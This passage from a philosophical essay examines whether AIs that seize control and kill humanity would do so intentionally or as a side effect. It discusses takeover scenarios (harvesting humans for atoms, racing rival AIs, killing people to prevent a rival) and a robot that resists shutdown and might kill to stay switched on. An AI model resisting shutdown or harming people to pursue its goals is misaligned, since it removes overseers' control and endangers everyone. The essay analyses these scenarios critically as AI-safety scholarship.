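In the story of deliberate killing, a group of AIs runs an economy that no longer needs human workers, then harvests the biosphere, including the surviving humans, for building material and fuel. This story extends Yudkowsky's image, and Critch and Tsimerman also treat it as intentional killing.

### What it would cost to spare people

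The doctrine's traditional conditions forbid the AI's conduct in some of these scenarios. An AI that used people's bodies, or killed people to prevent a rival, would achieve its good effect by means of the bad one. An AI whose factories made the Earth uninhabitable could argue that the deaths did nothing for its plan, but it would still face the same tests of proportion and least harm as the company.

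Sparing people seems to require very little of the AIs. Greenblatt guesses that it would slow their expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. He thinks this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that refused to give up a billionth would fail any version of Walzer's requirement that asked for some sacrifice.

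Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter. But he thinks preserving the Earth would also probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so moving people to a shelter would not be the least harmful option. Storing their minds as computer simulations might take only a trillionth, but an AI that did this without their consent would be saving almost nothing at their expense.

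Greenblatt lists three circumstances in which a slight concern for people would not be enough to save them:

- The AI may be impatient, so that a month's delay now costs it far more than the resources it would lose.
- Several AIs may be racing each other, and one that slowed down to spare people might lose a large share of the resources.
- The AI may be irrational or simply never get round to it, because sparing people is such a low priority.

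Impatience, neglect or a race might explain why an AI would kill people, but only the race could help to justify it. An impatient AI loses a lot by waiting because of what it happens to want, and we wouldn't excuse a manager who cleared a forest in the nesting season because she hated waiting. An AI that never got round to sparing people would be like a manager who didn't care about the birds, except that its neglect would kill billions of people.

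Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover, because a few days' lead could be decisive for one side even though it gains nothing for the AIs as a group. An AI in such a race could argue that if it had slowed down, a rival would have taken the resources and killed everyone anyway. If that is true, the AI has a real excuse, as a company might if its competitors were certain to clear the same forest. But an AI has this excuse only if it can't make an agreement with its rivals, and together the AIs would still be killing people to settle a dispute among themselves.

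A more serious reply to the argument that an AI would lose little by sparing humans is that a billionth of a very large amount may still be very large. Soares measures the value of speed in the extra galaxies an AI could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. If the AI would fill those galaxies with happy beings, someone who thinks only total happiness matters might accept that a month's delay is a greater loss than the deaths of eight billion people. The hunter's defence had the same form, since he weighed the deer against the people he fed, but the AI's numbers are much larger.

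The reply doesn't work for people who believe in moral constraints, because on their view nobody may kill humanity to make room for happier successors. It also works only if the AI's goals are good. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxies with something nobody enjoys would have no benefit to weigh against the deaths, so its case would be weaker than the company's, even if the company is growing flowers.

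### How far the comparison with wild animals goes

Hawking asked us to imagine humanity in the position of the ants. People who clear land usually have no ill will towards the animals there, just as Hawking's AI has none towards us, but they often end up killing the animals that come back. Competition makes restraint expensive for them too. A farmer who leaves a tenth of her land as forest may lose business to a neighbour who doesn't.

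Greenblatt remarks that people and organisations hardly ever pursue tiny, cheap priorities well when these are unrelated to the rest of their work. Moving Hawking's anthill would presumably add very little to the dam's budget, but the people in charge of a dam don't think about anthills. Greenblatt thinks that AIs running a massive industrial expansion might handle such priorities better.

Animals sometimes do well because they are useful to someone stronger. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees. They can be a nuisance, and people could eradicate them if they thought it worth the effort, but people understand pollination and so have a selfish reason to protect them. The same piece describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. The squirrels were of no use to the company. People might be useful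 to an AI for a while, but Soares doubts that this would last, because an AI that could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner would have no reason to go on trading with the person.

The largest difference is how much the stronger party must give up to spare the weaker one. Christiano's figure for a trillionth of humanity's resources implies that a billionth is about $100,000 a year. People already spend far more than that on wild animals. Commenters on the American rule of 2026 said that $483 million had gone into habitat for protected species, which would cover nearly 5,000 years at that rate. People still clear habitat because animals often need land that people want for food. The company would lose a tenth of its harvest by sparing a tenth of the forest. That is a share of one company's crop, not of everything humanity owns, but the fraction is a hundred million times larger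 than a billionth.

Our treatment of wild animals is a poor guide to what an AI would do. People care about animals enough to give up a little for them, but the animals die because saving them would require giving up much more. An AI that cared about us to the same small degree might spare us, since it would have to give up far less to do so. The comparison with ants frightens people because it suggests that the AI would care even less than that, but how people treat animals isn't evidence of whether it would.

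The moral comparison also depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. A company that clears a forest because people would otherwise starve has at least a serious reason. An AI that made the Earth uninhabitable to gain a month would cause far greater harm to avoid losing a far smaller share of what it had. Someone could consistently think that the company's clearing was justified and the AI's expansion was not, although both killed only as a side effect.

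Unlike displaced squirrels, people would have a complaint even if an AI resettled them comfortably, because they regard the Earth as theirs and would want to be asked. Seizing the planet would therefore be a serious intentional wrong, even if the AI didn't intend any deaths. Nearly every view that includes moral constraints on how others may be treated applies them to people, including hybrid views that exclude squirrels. But if a view excludes squirrels because they can't plan their lives, a being with far richer plans than ours could make a similar argument for excluding us.

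### Whether an AI can intend a death

Distinguishing deliberate harm from side effects assumes that an AI can have intentions. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that AI systems have intentions, and some avoid the term. Others have tried to define intention without assuming anything about the system's feelings or experiences.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) starts from roughly the same test as Bennett's, that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb also endangers Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he doesn't intend to kill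 her.

The simple test, under which an agent intends an effect only if it would not have acted without it, fails when the agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough to use the bomb. He would have acted without the effect on either one, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave the agent with no reason to act if they were already settled. For Louis, that set contains both deaths. This matters for AI because Soares thinks an AI would have more than one sufficient reason to kill humanity. It might want people's atoms and also want to prevent a rival, with either reason being enough. Under the simple test, it would have intended neither outcome, but under the corrected test it would have intended both.

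*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach further. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without the fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

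The definition clearly classifies some of the scenarios. Suppose that everyone would die of an unrelated cause whatever the AI did. An AI that wanted factories would still want to build them, so it does not intend the deaths that building them causes. An AI that attacked people only to stop them from creating a rival would no longer need to attack, so it does intend the deaths.

Steps taken to reach a goal count as intended too. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, and which resists attempts to switch it off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. By their definition, the robot intends to resist. If it killed someone to stay switched on, it would intend the killing too, even though its goal was only to fetch coffee.

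The case of the atoms is harder because the definition depends on a diagram of causes and effects as the agent sees them. If the diagram shows the AI killing people and then collecting their atoms, the deaths are a step towards the goal and so are intended. But if it shows the AI taking bodies apart, with the atoms as one result and the deaths as another, the AI intends to take the bodies apart and merely foresees the deaths. This is a formal version of the terror bomber's excuse. Quinn's classification avoids the problem because, in either diagram, the AI intends to do something to people's bodies that kills them.

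An AI's developers usually can't read such a diagram off the system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. Experimenters guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does, which would indicate that it had intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues tested an AI that had learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the AI ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another version, trained with coins in many places, picked up the coin and stopped heading for the end.

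Ward and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, acts with intent. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a possible heart attack, the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

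The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. They also say it is unclear how far language models fit their assumption that an agent adapts reliably to changes in its situation.

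A similar test could show whether an AI's plan is aimed at people or would harm them only as a side effect. We could give a system a simulated task and tell it that everyone nearby had already left, or that they would survive whatever it did. If it dropped part of its plan on hearing that they had left, that part had been aimed at them. But we would learn little from the test if the system behaved differently inside a simulation than outside one.

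The law might not require such evidence. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) includes, among the features a legal definition would need, that an extremely likely side effect of an intended result can count as intended even if the agent doesn't want it. This is roughly the rule in *Woollin*. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition. An AI that was certain its factories would kill everyone would therefore intend the deaths by Ashton's standard but not by theirs. The AI would act the same way under either standard, so the choice between them matters mainly for blame.

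Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. Their degree of blame starts with how much likelier the agent made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, and multiplies this by a factor that falls as the alternative becomes more expensive:

degree of blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less an action's cost reduces the blame for not taking it. Suppose that an AI could certainly have saved everyone by giving up a billionth of its resources, and we set N at about the value of all its resources. Its degree of blame is almost exactly 1, the maximum, even though it intended no deaths.

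The formula assigns less blame to AIs in a race. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, fish stocks collapse because too many fishermen fish. If each fisherman reasonably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would probably have changed nothing, so his degree of blame is low. The individual degrees of blame may add up to much less than full blame for the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, who could have prevented the collapse and is almost fully to blame. They leave open how to divide that blame among the fishermen. The same problem would arise if a group of AIs ruined the Earth while competing for it.

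We could calculate a degree of blame for any system with something like beliefs and preferences, but resenting it might still be pointless. According to Strawson, there are people we try to manage instead of resenting, and an AI incapable of concern for anyone might belong with them. Its developers would not belong with them, and if they had known that their system might kill people, they could not excuse themselves by saying they never wanted it to kill anyone.
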